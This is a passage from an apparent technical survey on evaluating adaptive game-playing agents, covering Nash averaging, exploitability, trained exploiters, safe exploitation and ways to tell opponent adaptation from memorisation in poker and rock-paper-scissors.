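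By the plain average, X is the best agent. If the designers add a second, identical caller, Y becomes the best.

To find the Nash average, let q be the weight on the raiser. X then scores 0.8q + 0.4(1 − q), and Y scores 0.5q + 0.6(1 − q). Z does worse than X against both opponents, so the first chooser never picks it. If q is high, the first chooser can pick X and do well, and if q is low, it can pick Y. The second chooser holds the best available score to its minimum by making X and Y equal:

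0.4 + 0.4q = 0.6 − 0.1q

The solution is q = 0.4, which gives both agents 0.56. When a second caller joins the pool, the callers' combined weight is still 0.6. Many ways of dividing that weight between them are equilibria. The method uses the one with maximum entropy, which is the most even split, so each caller gets 0.3. All three scores stay the same.

Nash averaging often ties the leading agents, as it does with X and Y, because every agent that the first chooser picks with positive probability has the same Nash average. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 players on 54 Atari games, human performance tied with the best programs of the time.

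### What Nash averaging leaves open

The protection against copies has an exception. Suppose agents A and B draw with each other, and agent C loses to A by 2 points and to B by 1. Every mixture of A and B is then an equilibrium. The most even one, which has the highest entropy, weights them equally and gives C an average of −1.5. If a copy of B joins the pool, the most even equilibrium gives A, B and the copy a third of the weight each, and C's average rises to −1.33 because entropy counts the copy as a separate option. Liu and colleagues identify this weakness and propose a replacement for entropy that accounts for similarity between options.

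Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the weights can jump when scores change slightly. If two opponents are similar but not identical, such as two maniacs with slightly different strategies, sampling error could therefore move much of the weight from one to the other.

The units of the scores also affect the weights. The second chooser favors opponents against whom agents score low, and in raw chips these are the opponents who can lose only a little. In the Kuhn held-out pool, the rounded-equilibrium player would get nearly all the weight, and every competent agent would have a Nash average close to zero. Balduzzi and colleagues rescaled the scores in each Atari game to run from 0 to 1 before computing the weights. Dividing by best-response ceilings would serve the same purpose in poker, but opponents whose ceilings are nearly zero would have to be dealt with first.

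Nash averaging is also limited to two-player zero-sum games. With more players or partly shared interests, several equilibria may give different scores, with no obvious way to choose between them. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the protection against copies to these games. It uses a broader kind of equilibrium, in which players may coordinate their choices, and rates each strategy by how much a player would gain or lose by switching to it. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) also covers voting methods, including Ranked Pairs, under which copies cannot change the top-ranked agent in a standard election.

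Whether copies should count depends on the purpose of the test. If four in five players at a poker site call too often, a pool made up mostly of callers is an accurate sample, and removing the copies would make the average less useful. Li and Wellman (2024), in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, defend equilibrium weights by arguing that agents are less likely to meet obviously flawed opponents in practice. They add that a tester who expects particular flaws should measure performance against those flaws. AlphaExploitem is built to profit from flawed opponents, so its designers should weight opponents by how common their flaws are among the players it will face.

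## What a match against an equilibrium strategy can and cannot show

In a two-player zero-sum game, a match against an equilibrium policy involves no weighting of opponents, because there is only one. The most an agent can expect to win is the value of the game, which averages zero over the two seats, so the agent can at best break even.

The result also sets a minimum for the agent's exploitability. If σ₂* is an equilibrium policy for player 2, then for any policy σ₁

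0 ≤ v₁ − u₁(σ₁, σ₂*) ≤ ex(σ₁)

The first inequality holds because no strategy can win more than the value against σ₂*. The second holds because a best response to σ₁ wins at least as much against it as σ₂* does. A loss too large to be bad luck therefore proves that the agent makes mistakes, and a best-responding opponent could win at least that much. Scores against flawed opponents provide no similar proof, because an agent can beat such opponents while making many mistakes of its own.

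In Kuhn poker, for example, a first player with a queen should pass. Against the equilibrium policy, passing loses an average of 1/3 of a chip. Betting loses an average of 1/2, because the opponent folds with a jack and calls with a king. Each bet with a queen costs 1/6 of a chip more than passing.

The match can also show whether an adaptive agent tries to exploit weaknesses its opponent doesn't have. An equilibrium player acts partly at random, so a few dozen hands will contain streaks. An agent that sees four folds in a row may conclude that its opponent folds too often and start betting its queens, at a cost of 1/6 of a chip each time. This kind of overreaction may explain why StratFormer won less than the equilibrium policy did against four of its six mildly biased opponents. But if the agent instead responds by bluffing more often with jacks, the match result won't reveal the overreaction,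 because those extra bluffs cost nothing against the equilibrium policy.

### Mistakes that cost nothing against equilibrium play

An equilibrium policy usually mixes its actions at rates that make several replies equally good. An agent that uses only those replies earns the value of the game, however often it uses each one. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent that always plays rock breaks even on average against an opponent that chooses uniformly at random, but it loses every round to one that always plays paper.

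Some mistakes in poker lose money against an equilibrium strategy, but many others do not. Two of the Kuhn poker opponents that Murgoci and colleagues wrote, the Maniac and the Nit, differ only in how they play a jack and a queen. The Maniac always bluffs with a jack and always calls with a queen, while the Nit never does either. Both break even against the equilibrium player.

A first player who passes with a jack loses 1 chip. If the first player bluffs instead, an equilibrium player with a king calls and wins 2 chips. With a queen, the equilibrium player calls a third of the time, so the bluff loses 2 chips in those cases and wins 1 in the rest, for an average of zero. The equilibrium player is equally likely to hold either card, so bluffing also loses 1 chip on average. Similarly, the equilibrium player bluffs at a rate that makes calling and folding with a queen equally good for the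 other player.

A best response wins 0.25 chips a hand from either opponent, but it plays differently against each. Against the Maniac, it calls with queens to catch bluffs. Against the Nit, it folds queens to every bet, and it bluffs with jacks because the Nit folds everything except a king.

The same paper lists the chips per hand that the equilibrium policy and the best response win from all seven Kuhn training opponents, averaged over the two seats.

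| Opponent | Equilibrium policy wins | Best response wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bets every queen but never a king | 0.166 | 0.217 |
| Never bets and always folds | 0.144 | 1.000 |
| Always bets | 0.111 | 0.333 |
| Calling station | 0.096 | 0.375 |
| Bets every jack but never a king | 0.036 | 0.417 |
| Maniac | 0.000 | 0.250 |
| Nit | 0.000 | 0.250 |

Of the seven opponents, the one that loses most to the equilibrium policy is also the least exploitable. Ranking them by their results against that policy would put it last, behind a player that folds every hand.

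The choice of equilibrium matters too. The first player's equilibrium policies in Kuhn poker, which differ in the probability γ of betting a king at the start, do not all punish the same mistakes. When seated second, the calling station calls half of all bets with a jack, the lowest card, and each such call costs it an extra chip. One deal in six gives the first player a king and the second a jack, so the equilibrium player's average winnings exceed the value of the game by

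1/6 × γ × 1/2 = γ/12

The value for the first seat is −1/18 of a chip a hand. If γ is zero, the equilibrium player never bets first and earns exactly that value, so the calling station wins 1/18 of a chip a hand. If γ is 1, the calling station loses 1/12 − 1/18 = 1/36 of a chip a hand. Murgoci and colleagues say their reference policy always bets the king, but their published score against the calling station corresponds to γ = 0.3. A report of such a match should state which equilibrium policy the agent faced.

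In larger games, a match against an equilibrium strategy can still greatly understate how much an agent would lose to a best response. The Leduc version of the Nit loses about 0.03 a hand to the equilibrium policy and 0.604 to a best response. Timbers and colleagues' A2C agent lost 0.72 chips a hand to a near-equilibrium policy in Leduc, less than a third of the 2.39 (half its NashConv) that a best response could win. In Liar's Dice, a bluffing game with hidden dice, the corresponding figures were 0.655 and 0.79, so the loss in the match was over four-fifths of what a best response could win.

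AlphaExploitem's near-even result against an equilibrium strategy in Leduc is therefore good evidence that it rarely blunders. Murgoci and colleagues also take it as a sign that the agent recognises strong opponents and adjusts to them. The result cannot show this, because an agent that avoided blunders but never adjusted would do as well.

### Searching for a best response

Researchers look for an opponent that beats the agent in order to find mistakes that an equilibrium strategy does not exploit. In small games they can compute the best response exactly. In larger games they can't, so they use a strong exploiter, a policy chosen or trained to beat one particular agent. The exploiter's winnings are a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. If it wins nothing, the agent may still have weaknesses that a stronger exploiter would find.

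The method that takes the least computation is to play the agent against every member of an existing population and record its worst result. Lanctot and colleagues did this for the 43 rock-paper-scissors programs, which lost an average of 316.1 points a match to whichever other program did best against them. The researchers then trained eight exploiters against each program, using two learning algorithms and four lengths of memory, and kept the most successful. Against these, the programs lost an average of 420.3 points. The average loss to the population was therefore 75.2% of the average loss to the trained exploiters, and for most programs the share was between 50% and 100%. Training the exploiters took millions of matches per program, so the researchers mainly used the population for their other tests.

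Taking the worst of many noisy results exaggerates small weaknesses. The uniform mixture has zero exploitability, but its measured worst result was a loss of 9.31 points. Measured losses of about 10 points are therefore hard to distinguish from zero.

Larger differences are informative, but a match against the uniform mixture would not reveal any of them. For example, tracking the previous two rounds instead of one made the regret minimisers easier to exploit. Their worst losses were between 100 and 155 points, compared with 48 to 91 for those that tracked one round, although both groups scored about equally well against the population.

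A stronger method is to freeze the agent and train an exploiter against it. Timbers and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with a search through possible continuations of the game. In Leduc, their exploiter found 93% of the A2C agent's NashConv. They also tested it in a much larger poker game against simple players whose exploitability they could calculate. It found 99% of the available winnings against a random player but only 69% against one that always calls. An older method, local best response, which uses a shallow search and hand-written poker rules, found 65% against the random player and 99% against the caller. Since each method missed about a third of the winnings in a case where the other found nearly all of them, a careful evaluator would run both and report the higher figure.

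Timbers and colleagues' search uses the frozen agent's policy to calculate the exact probability of each possible hidden state, which takes too long in games with many of them. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models* (Li, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) replaces this calculation with a neural network that learns to generate plausible hidden states.

A trained exploiter can reveal serious weaknesses in an agent that seems strong. In *VGC-Bench*, Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained agents for competitive Pokémon battles, in which each player picks four creatures from a team of six and commands two at a time. Their best agent, trained with a single team, won all five matches against an intermediate player and two of five against an advanced one. It also won some matches against a player who had qualified for the world championships.

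The researchers then trained an exploiter against the best agent from each of four groups, which had trained with 1, 3, 10 and 30 teams respectively. They started each exploiter from a policy that imitated human players, because an exploiter that began by playing at random might never win and would then have nothing to learn from. After 3 million training steps, the exploiters won almost 100% of their matches against all four agents.

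No one has computed an equilibrium for a game this large, so the agents could not be tested against one. Matches between the agents were no substitute, because the results formed a cycle. With one team, the agent trained by fictitious play won 83 of 100 games against a version of itself that had started from human play. That version won 83 of 100 against a third agent, which beat the first agent 62 to 38.

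When every exploiter wins almost every match, the win rate no longer separates better agents from worse ones. Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring how much training the exploiter needs, since a weakness that takes millions of games to find is less serious than one any beginner would find by chance.

### Testing whole sessions

An adaptive agent with a frozen network still changes its play in response to what happened earlier in the session, and an opponent can use this to bait it.

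Suppose an agent for 1,000-round rock-paper-scissors plays the uniform mixture for the first 50 rounds. If the opponent has used one move at least 40 times, the agent plays the move that beats it for the remaining 950 rounds. Otherwise it keeps playing the uniform mixture. The agent breaks even against an equilibrium player and wins about 950 points against an opponent that always plays rock. An exploiter that faces only the opening rounds finds nothing to exploit. But an opponent that plays rock for 50 rounds and then scissors breaks even on average in the opening and wins all 950 remaining rounds.

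An exploiter for an adaptive agent therefore needs to play complete sessions, remember what has happened and train on the total score. It cannot otherwise learn to accept an early loss in return for larger winnings later. The opponents that Murgoci and colleagues used for testing cannot make this trade-off, because none of them adapts to the agent.

Shen and How (2022), in *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*, measured adaptation and its risks separately. In their simulations, two agents control different parts of one robot's body, and one tries to move it forwards while the other tries to move it backwards. Shen and How first trained an exploiter against the agent being tested, then froze the exploiter. The agent adapted to this frozen exploiter using a fixed amount of recorded play. Meanwhile, a second exploiter, which began as a copy of the first, kept training against the agent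 as it changed. The agent's score against the frozen exploiter shows how well it adapts, and its score against the second shows how exploitable it becomes in the process. The first score could rise steadily while the second collapses.

If the opponent learns, results from early in a session may also fail to predict later ones. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) gives the example of a program that becomes less likely to err in a position each time that position comes up. A strategy that won its practice games by relying on those errors is less likely to win the next one. Evaluators can allow for this by reporting separate scores for the early and late parts of a session.

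### Safe exploitation

Safe exploitation methods let an agent exploit an opponent's weaknesses while limiting how much it can lose if it has misjudged those weaknesses. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, introduced ε-safe strategies, which earn at least the value of the game minus ε on average against any opponent. An equilibrium policy has ε = 0, and a larger ε allows more exploitation.

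Rock-paper-scissors shows what a given amount of risk can buy. Suppose the opponent appears to be the 20/20/60 program, which favours scissors.

| Policy | Average win per round against the 20/20/60 program | Most it can lose per round on average |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform mixture | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform mixture two-thirds of the time, rock otherwise | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Rock two-thirds of the time, scissors otherwise | 0.27 | 0.33 |
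| Always rock | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The third policy earns two-thirds of the maximum at a third of the risk. That is twice what the second policy earns at the same risk by mixing safe play with the best response.

Restricted Nash response, which Johanson and colleagues published in 2007, finds such policies automatically. The agent solves a modified game in which the opponent follows the agent's model of it with probability p and plays freely otherwise. In this example, the solution is the uniform mixture if p is below 5/9, a mix of rock and scissors in the proportions above if p is between 5/9 and 5/6, and always-rock if p is higher. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) notes that the solution is always the best reply to the model among ε-safe strategies for some ε.

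An agent can exploit some opponents without risk of falling below the value of the game. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, Jeary and Turrini (2023) describe a method that Ganzfried and Sandholm published in 2015. It relies on gifts, which are mistakes that reduce the opponent's expected payoff against an equilibrium policy. For example, calling a bet with a jack in Kuhn poker is a gift of one chip. The agent keeps a running total of the gifts it has received and deviates from equilibrium only when doing so could lose no more than that total.

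Gifts are the mistakes that a match against an equilibrium policy detects. The Maniac and the Nit never make one, so an agent can win 0.25 chips a hand from them only by risking some of its guaranteed value. Gifts are impossible in rock-paper-scissors. The method needs an exact equilibrium policy, so applying it to large games requires a further compromise. Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with the worst-case result of the agent's starting policy.

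In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) check each policy before the agent uses it. Their program counts how often the opponent takes each action in 12 types of situation in Leduc. It treats a frequency as a weakness only when a confidence interval puts it more than ten percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. Under their assumptions, the chance of any false alarm in a session against an equilibrium player is at most 5%. The program then computes restricted responses for several values of p, calculates the exact exploitability of each, and plays only those that are exploitable for at most 0.15 chips a hand. A mistaken model of the opponent can reduce the agent's winnings, but the agent's expected loss stays within that limit, even against an opponent that adapts.

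Li and Huang tested the program in 800-hand sessions against 24 flawed opponents. By the end of a session, it was winning 0.209 chips a hand more than the equilibrium policy would guarantee, compared with 1.169 for a best response. A version that played a best response to the same model half the time and equilibrium otherwise won slightly more (0.227), but its exploitability reached 2.04.

The program also played an opponent that baited it by showing obvious weaknesses, then switched to a best response once the program began to exploit them. The program lost 0.009 chips a hand overall, compared with 1.25 without the limit on exploitability.

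This caution makes the program slow to learn. Half of the 24 opponents deviated slightly from equilibrium in many situations instead of making one or two large mistakes. The program gathered enough evidence to act against only one of these twelve after 800 hands, and against seven after 5,000. The guarantee depends on calculating exact best responses, which limits the method to small games. In a larger game, a trained exploiter would give only a lower bound on exploitability, so a policy could pass the check while exceeding the limit.

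Other recent work considers how an agent should use its allowance. *SafeAdapt-Poker* (2026) limits how much the agent can deviate over a whole session, so exploiting a small weakness now may leave too little room to exploit a larger one later. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) deals with poker hands that end before the players show their cards. The agent can make unusual plays to learn more about its opponent, but these must also stay within the safety limit.

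### Training against an optimal opponent

If equilibrium opponents leave many mistakes unpunished in a test, agents should also learn poorly by training against them. *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* (Raghu, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) supports this with an experiment on a game that has a simple formula for perfect play. An attacker has pieces on levels numbered 0 to K and wins by getting one to level K. Each turn, the attacker divides the pieces into two sets. The defender destroys one set, and every piece in the other moves up a level.

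If the defender chose at random, a piece at level l would reach the top with probability 2^−(K−l). The potential of a position is the sum of these probabilities over all its pieces. With K = 3 and one piece on each of levels 0, 1 and 2, the potential is 1/8 + 1/4 + 1/2 = 0.875. If the potential starts below 1, the defender can always win by destroying the set with the higher potential each turn. The attacker can always win if it starts at 1 or above.

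Defenders trained against an optimal attacker, starting from a potential of 0.95, did well against that attacker but much worse against one that divides the pieces into two uneven sets. The uneven attacker should be easier to beat, because destroying the larger set removes more than half of the potential.

The likely reason is that the optimal attacker makes the two sets as equal as it can. If it divides a potential of 0.95 into two sets of 0.475, the defender can destroy either one, because the remaining pieces then move up and their potential doubles back to 0.95. A defender can therefore win many games without learning to compare sets. If the other attacker offers sets of 0.855 and 0.095, the defender can win easily by destroying the larger one, which leaves a potential of 0.19, but destroying the smaller one leaves 1.71, a lost position against good play. Raghu and colleagues found that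 some of their trained defenders would even destroy an empty set and spare one that contained a piece.

Defenders trained against an attacker that was also learning did noticeably better against the uneven attacker, although they had not faced it in training. A learning attacker makes mistakes, so these defenders presumably encountered a wider range of positions.

Later training methods such as AlphaExploitem's deliberately combine strong opponents with flawed ones. Lanctot and colleagues trained a rock-paper-scissors agent, PopRL, against the 43 contest programs and another learning copy of itself. It averaged 258 points a match against the population, and its worst average result against any one program was a loss of 11 points. However, PopRL had trained against all 43 programs, so this small worst-case loss does not show how it would fare against an exploiter it had never met.

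### Games with shared or mixed interests

When players share interests, an equilibrium policy is not a neutral test opponent, because different equilibria can require different behaviour. In the lever game, both players choosing lever 3 is one equilibrium and both choosing lever 7 is another. An agent's score with an equilibrium partner therefore shows only whether the two follow the same convention.

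The same problem arises when interests partly conflict. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each prefers to go straight while the other swerves. In one equilibrium the first driver goes straight and the second swerves, and in another the roles are reversed. An agent that always goes straight gets its best result if its equilibrium opponent swerves, but crashes if that opponent goes straight too.

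Games with three or more players have no neutral equilibrium opponent either, even if they are zero-sum. Jeary and Turrini write that it is still an open question which strategy should count as optimal, even in very small games of this kind.

Searching for the worst possible partner does not help in a cooperative game. A partner chosen to make the agent fail can always pick a different lever from the agent, or never cook in Overcooked, so every agent, good or bad, would get the lowest possible score. Searching for the best partner would find one that follows the agent's own conventions, which would hide any difficulty the agent has with other partners.

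An evaluator who wants to use an equilibrium in such games therefore has to choose one and defend the choice. Li and colleagues faced this problem in Deal or No Deal, a negotiation game in which two players divide books, hats and basketballs that each of them values differently. Their agent trains against a mixture of earlier policies, and they had to decide how to weight them. They proposed the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises

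(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are the players' payoffs from a deal and d₁ and d₂ are what they get without one. Suppose both get nothing if they fail to agree. A deal worth 9 to one player and 2 to the other has a product of 18, while a deal worth 6 and 5 has a product of 30. Both deals have the same total value, so a rule that maximised the total could not choose between them. The bargaining rule prefers the more even deal.

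In tests with human participants, the best of the resulting agents achieved about as much total value as people did when negotiating with each other. But the bargaining rule includes a standard of fairness, so a test partner chosen by that rule would favour agents that share the standard. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that in games with mixed interests or more than two players, testing against a varied population may be the only satisfying way to evaluate an agent.

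## Telling adaptation from memorisation

A good score against held-out opponents often serves as evidence that an agent adapts. Spelled out, the argument has three steps:

1. The agent scores well against opponents it never met in training.
2. It cannot have memorised answers to opponents it never met.
3. Therefore it adapts, changing its play during a session in response to what the opponent does.

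The conclusion does not follow from the first two steps, because an agent can beat an unfamiliar opponent without working out how it plays. Similarly, Run and Ding (2026) argue in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* that, for single agents in changing environments, neither a high average score nor success on held-out tasks is enough to establish adaptation.

### Other ways to beat a stranger

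An agent that beats held-out opponents may still play the same way against everyone. If all the held-out opponents in rock-paper-scissors favour scissors, an agent that always plays rock will beat them without observing their moves. In Leduc, the equilibrium policy, which never adapts, wins money from AlphaExploitem's held-out pool. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* that training encourages this. An agent that practises with many partners can settle on one compromise that works reasonably well with all of them, because that is easier to learn than several strategies and a way to choose among them.

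The held-out opponents may also resemble the training opponents. Murgoci and colleagues describe their twelve Leduc test opponents as "novel combinations or perturbations" of the training styles. A response memorised for the training maniac probably also works against the milder held-out maniac.

Finally, the agent may recognise that a new opponent belongs to a familiar type. It then responds to that opponent, but with a strategy it learned for the type during training.

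### When a fixed policy is enough

How much adaptation can add depends on the pool. Take opponents that do not react to earlier rounds, and let u(σ, o) be the average payoff of policy σ against opponent o, where σ also ignores earlier rounds. The room for adaptation is

mean over o of [max over σ of u(σ, o)] − max over σ of [mean over o of u(σ, o)]

The first term is what an agent would earn if it knew each opponent in advance. The second is the most a single policy can earn against the whole pool. If the pool consists of always-scissors and the program that plays 20/20/60, rock is the best response to both, so the difference is zero. If the pool consists of always-rock, always-paper and always-scissors, an agent that knew its opponent would win every round, while every fixed policy averages zero.

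Ni and colleagues use a signalling game in which a player who adapts to its partner can score much more than one who does not. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a random number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four signals. Bob either guesses the number, scoring 1 if right and −1 if wrong, or sits out and scores 0. He then learns the true number. Different Alices use different codes to match signals to numbers. If every code is equally likely, a Bob who ignores earlier rounds guesses right a quarter of the time and loses half a point per guess on average, so he does best by sitting out every round, for a total of 0. A Bob who remembers which signal went with which number, and guesses only when he can be sure, averages about 13 points in total. A high score with new Alices is therefore strong evidence here that Bob uses the earlier rounds.

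Adaptation can also help in negotiation. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, studied a game in which a buyer with a private budget and a seller with a private cost exchange messages to negotiate a price. They prove that no single policy is best against all opponents, either in this game or in a second one about trading resources. For any policy, there is an opponent against which it earns at most 1/M of what the best response earns, where M is the number of possible messages. For example, a seller might agree to a good price only after receiving one particular message and otherwise refuse to deal. Every policy has at least one message that it sends with probability 1/M or less, and the seller could be waiting for that one.

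Such sellers are contrived, so the proof does not show that adapting helps much against ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues also played seven prompts against one another. Most told a language model to bargain in a certain style, such as cunning, desperate or fair-minded, and no prompt was consistently the best. This result is better evidence that a negotiator gains from knowing whom it faces, although a compromise policy might still achieve much of that gain.

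### Recognising a type and playing a stored answer

Ni and colleagues built an agent that works by recognition. They trained ten pairs of partners in Overcooked with different rewards, then measured how similar the pairs were by swapping partners between them. The similarity of two pairs is the total score of the swapped pairs divided by the total score of the original pairs. If each original pair scores 100 and the swapped pairs score 80 and 60, the similarity is 140/200, or 0.7. They then used an algorithm to group similar pairs and trained one policy for each group.

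During play, the agent has to decide which group its partner belongs to. A neural network trained on all the groups predicts what the partner is trying to do, such as fetch an onion. Other networks, each trained on one group, predict this too. The agent selects the group whose network's predictions best match those of the general network, and uses the policy for that group.

In six of seven kitchens, this agent did at least as well with ten held-out partners as a single agent trained on the whole pool. It did so in all seven when the cooks could see only part of the kitchen. Ni and colleagues call this adaptation. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) uses the same word for a similar method, which groups strategies found in recorded play and chooses among learned responses during an episode.

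There is a good case for calling this adaptation, because the agent changes its play in response to its partner and the change helps. Run and Ding's definition would include it, since it requires only that a network with fixed weights use the interaction so far to infer the task and improve its later actions.

The argument against calling this adaptation is that the agent learns nothing new about how to respond. All its responses existed before the session began, and it has no suitable response to a partner unlike any of its groups. Run and Ding also lend this view some support, warning that a language-model agent may succeed by recognising a familiar task or retrieving a near-duplicate rather than by learning through feedback.

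The disagreement is partly about words, because an agent can both adapt and memorise. The rock-paper-scissors agent described earlier uses five opening moves to identify which of 100 programs it faces. It adapts, since it changes its play in response to the opponent, but it has also memorised those programs, since its answers work only against them.

To check whether memorisation could explain an agent's score against a new opponent, evaluators can play each of the agent's stored strategies against that opponent for whole sessions and record the best result. If the agent does no better than this, recognising which stored strategy to use is enough to explain its score. If it does clearly better, it is either working out something new or switching usefully between stored strategies. For an agent with no explicit list of strategies, evaluators can use the best responses to its training opponents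 instead.

### Hiding the history

An agent that adapts to its opponent needs a record of what the opponent has done. Murgoci and colleagues tested each trained AlphaExploitem agent normally and then with the record of past hands blanked out. The agent could still see its own cards and the betting in the current hand. The table compares each agent's average winnings per hand with those of the equilibrium policy.

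| Pool | Full history | History hidden | Equilibrium policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, training | 1.10 | 0.54 | 0.407 |
| Leduc, held-out | 1.16 | 0.52 | 0.535 |
| Kuhn, training | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.079 |
| Kuhn, held-out | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.038 |

Without its history, the agent won about half as much in Leduc and about a quarter as much in Kuhn. The drop in Leduc was slightly larger against held-out opponents than against training ones, so the history helped against new opponents too. A fixed policy would score the same with or without the history, so it cannot explain these results.

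It is less certain how much of the loss to attribute to adaptation. Murgoci and colleagues point out that the masked agent is not a clean control, since nothing in training forced the network to play well without a history, so blanking the record may damage its play in other ways. They nevertheless treat the loss as a lower bound on what the history contributes, partly because, they say, the masked agent won more than the equilibrium policy from both Leduc pools, but in their own figures it did so only against the training pool. They also note that the masked agent did no better than an agent trained only in the league, which suggests that it was a weak baseline. A weak baseline makes the contribution of the history look larger, so the loss could just as well be an overestimate.

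A cleaner control is an agent trained against the same opponents but without access to past hands, because training rewards it for learning the best fixed policy it can. Murgoci and colleagues trained such an agent, and AlphaExploitem earned more than it did from every hand-written opponent, although the difference was small against the most cautious ones.

Another option is to replace the history instead of removing it. Run and Ding recommend testing an agent in the same situation with several versions of its record, including an empty one, a valid one and a valid one with outdated material added. They define sensitivity to outdated material as

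S = J(valid record) − J(valid record plus outdated material)

where J is the agent's average score. Their survey leaves out multi-agent games, but the method carries over easily. Before a hand against a maniac, for example, a poker agent could receive a record of hands against the maniac, or the same record with some hands against a nit added. Both look like ordinary records to the network, so a change in play is easier to interpret than one caused by a blank input.

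Masking an agent's history still cannot distinguish recognising an opponent from working out a response during play, because the agent that identifies 100 programs from their opening moves would also perform far worse without its history.

### Scores within a session

An adaptive agent starts with no information about a new opponent, so its score should begin near the level of a good fixed policy and rise as it gathers evidence. The frequency counter in rock-paper-scissors behaves this way against randomly drawn mixtures. The slow start lowers the agent's total score, and as *ConventionPlay* notes, an agent trained for a whole population may earn less with a particular partner than a specialist would.

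Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found rising curves in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each episode lasted 100 rounds. The researchers defined each training opponent by five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. They did not tell the agent which opponent it faced. When they tested the agent against fixed strategies, it quickly moved to the best response within the episode.

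They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to steer the frozen one into cooperating on unfair terms. This would not have worked on an agent that ignored its opponent's moves, so it is further evidence that the frozen agent adapts. It also shows that an opponent can exploit that adaptation.

In a separate experiment, agents that split their training between these opponents and each other learned to cooperate with one another. When the researchers told each agent at the start whom it was facing, the agents defected against each other instead. Having to infer the opponent's identity therefore changed what the agents learned.

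A flat curve is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiate 20 times, each time giving them a record of their earlier negotiations, and compared one side's average reward in the first five negotiations and the last five. Most of the time, the average hardly changed. The model may have failed to adapt, but its opponent could also learn from the record, so improvements on both sides may have cancelled out. Testing against a fixed opponent would settle this. A curve can also be flat because a fixed policy is already the best response, or because the agent identifies its opponent within the first few moves.

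Liu and colleagues' own method did improve over repeated negotiations. It uses one model to imitate the opponent, simulates the outcome of each of several possible replies, and sends the most promising one. In the basic game, the seller's cost never changes, so a buyer could improve just by learning the lowest price the seller will accept. The researchers therefore also drew a new cost for every negotiation. The method still did well, so it had evidently learned more than one lowest price.

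A rising score may reflect practice at the game rather than learning about the opponent, as some of TactiCrafter's improvement in Minecraft probably did. Evaluators can change the opponent to find out which the agent has learned.

### Changing opponents midway

*From Player to Master* reports such a test of MemoPilot, a language model trained to write notes for a second model that plays the games. The player's weights never change. After each game, MemoPilot updates a list of hypotheses about the opponent, marks how well the evidence supports each one, and writes instructions for the next game. The player receives only the instructions.

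A game of rock-paper-scissors lasts six rounds, and the score is rounds won minus rounds lost. A game of limit Texas Hold'em is two hands with the same cards, with the players swapping seats in between, and the score is in chips. The researchers measured average scores over five games against a held-out opponent, B. In two of the conditions, MemoPilot had already played five games, either against B or against a different opponent, A, and kept its notes.

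| Condition | Rock-paper-scissors | Texas Hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 0.43 | −1.36 |
| Cold start against B | 3.28 | 2.03 |
| Five games against A, then B | 2.56 | 3.26 |
| Five games against B, then B | 5.22 | 3.58 |

In rock-paper-scissors, MemoPilot's notes were clearly specific to the opponent. Five earlier games against B raised its average score against B by 1.94, while five against A lowered it by 0.72. Even with outdated notes, MemoPilot scored far more than a player without notes, so it must have revised much of what it had written about A.

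The poker result is more ambiguous. Five games against the wrong opponent helped almost as much as five against the right one. *From Player to Master* takes the score of 3.26 as a sign that MemoPilot can revise its beliefs. But general advice that works against most of these opponents, such as raising more often, would produce the same pattern without any revision.

The cold-start averages also include a first game played without notes. If that game goes as badly as the others played without notes, the other four cold-start games average about 4.0 in rock-paper-scissors and 2.9 in poker. On this estimate, most of the apparent benefit of having played A in poker disappears, and the harm in rock-paper-scissors is greater than it appears from the table. Scores for each game after the switch would be more informative than averages.

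More frequent switches hurt MemoPilot in poker. Its average score fell from 2.03 against a constant opponent to 1.76 when the opponent changed every five games and 1.21 when it changed every two. It averaged 1.25 against an opponent that also kept notes. The 1.76 is hard to reconcile with the 3.26 that MemoPilot scored after a single switch, and the paper does not explain the difference. The paper does acknowledge that MemoPilot revises its notes cautiously, so they can be out of date when an opponent deliberately reverses its play.

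A record of past games is not enough for an agent to adapt. When the player received the full record instead of MemoPilot's notes, it averaged 0.02 in rock-paper-scissors, less than with no record. An accurate description of the opponent's strategy raised its average only to 0.75. An agent can therefore fail because it does not understand its opponent, or because it understands the opponent but cannot turn that understanding into good moves.

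*Epistemic Social Learning* (2026) measures recovery more precisely. Its learners play 1,000 rounds, and the opponent changes at least every 200. For the 100 rounds after each change, it adds up the learner's regret,

u*(t) − u(t)

where u(t) is what the learner earned in round t and u*(t) is the average payoff of the best move against the new opponent's true probabilities. An agent that recovers quickly has a low total.

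Another check is to bring back the first opponent. Run and Ding recommend returning to earlier conditions to catch agents that follow only the most recent evidence. If an agent meets opponent A, then B, then A again, and recovers faster against A the second time, it must have kept something it learned about A.

AlphaExploitem has had only a limited test of this kind. One of its held-out Kuhn opponents switches styles during a session, but Murgoci and colleagues report only AlphaExploitem's average result against that opponent, which combines the hands before and after each switch.

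### Looking inside the network

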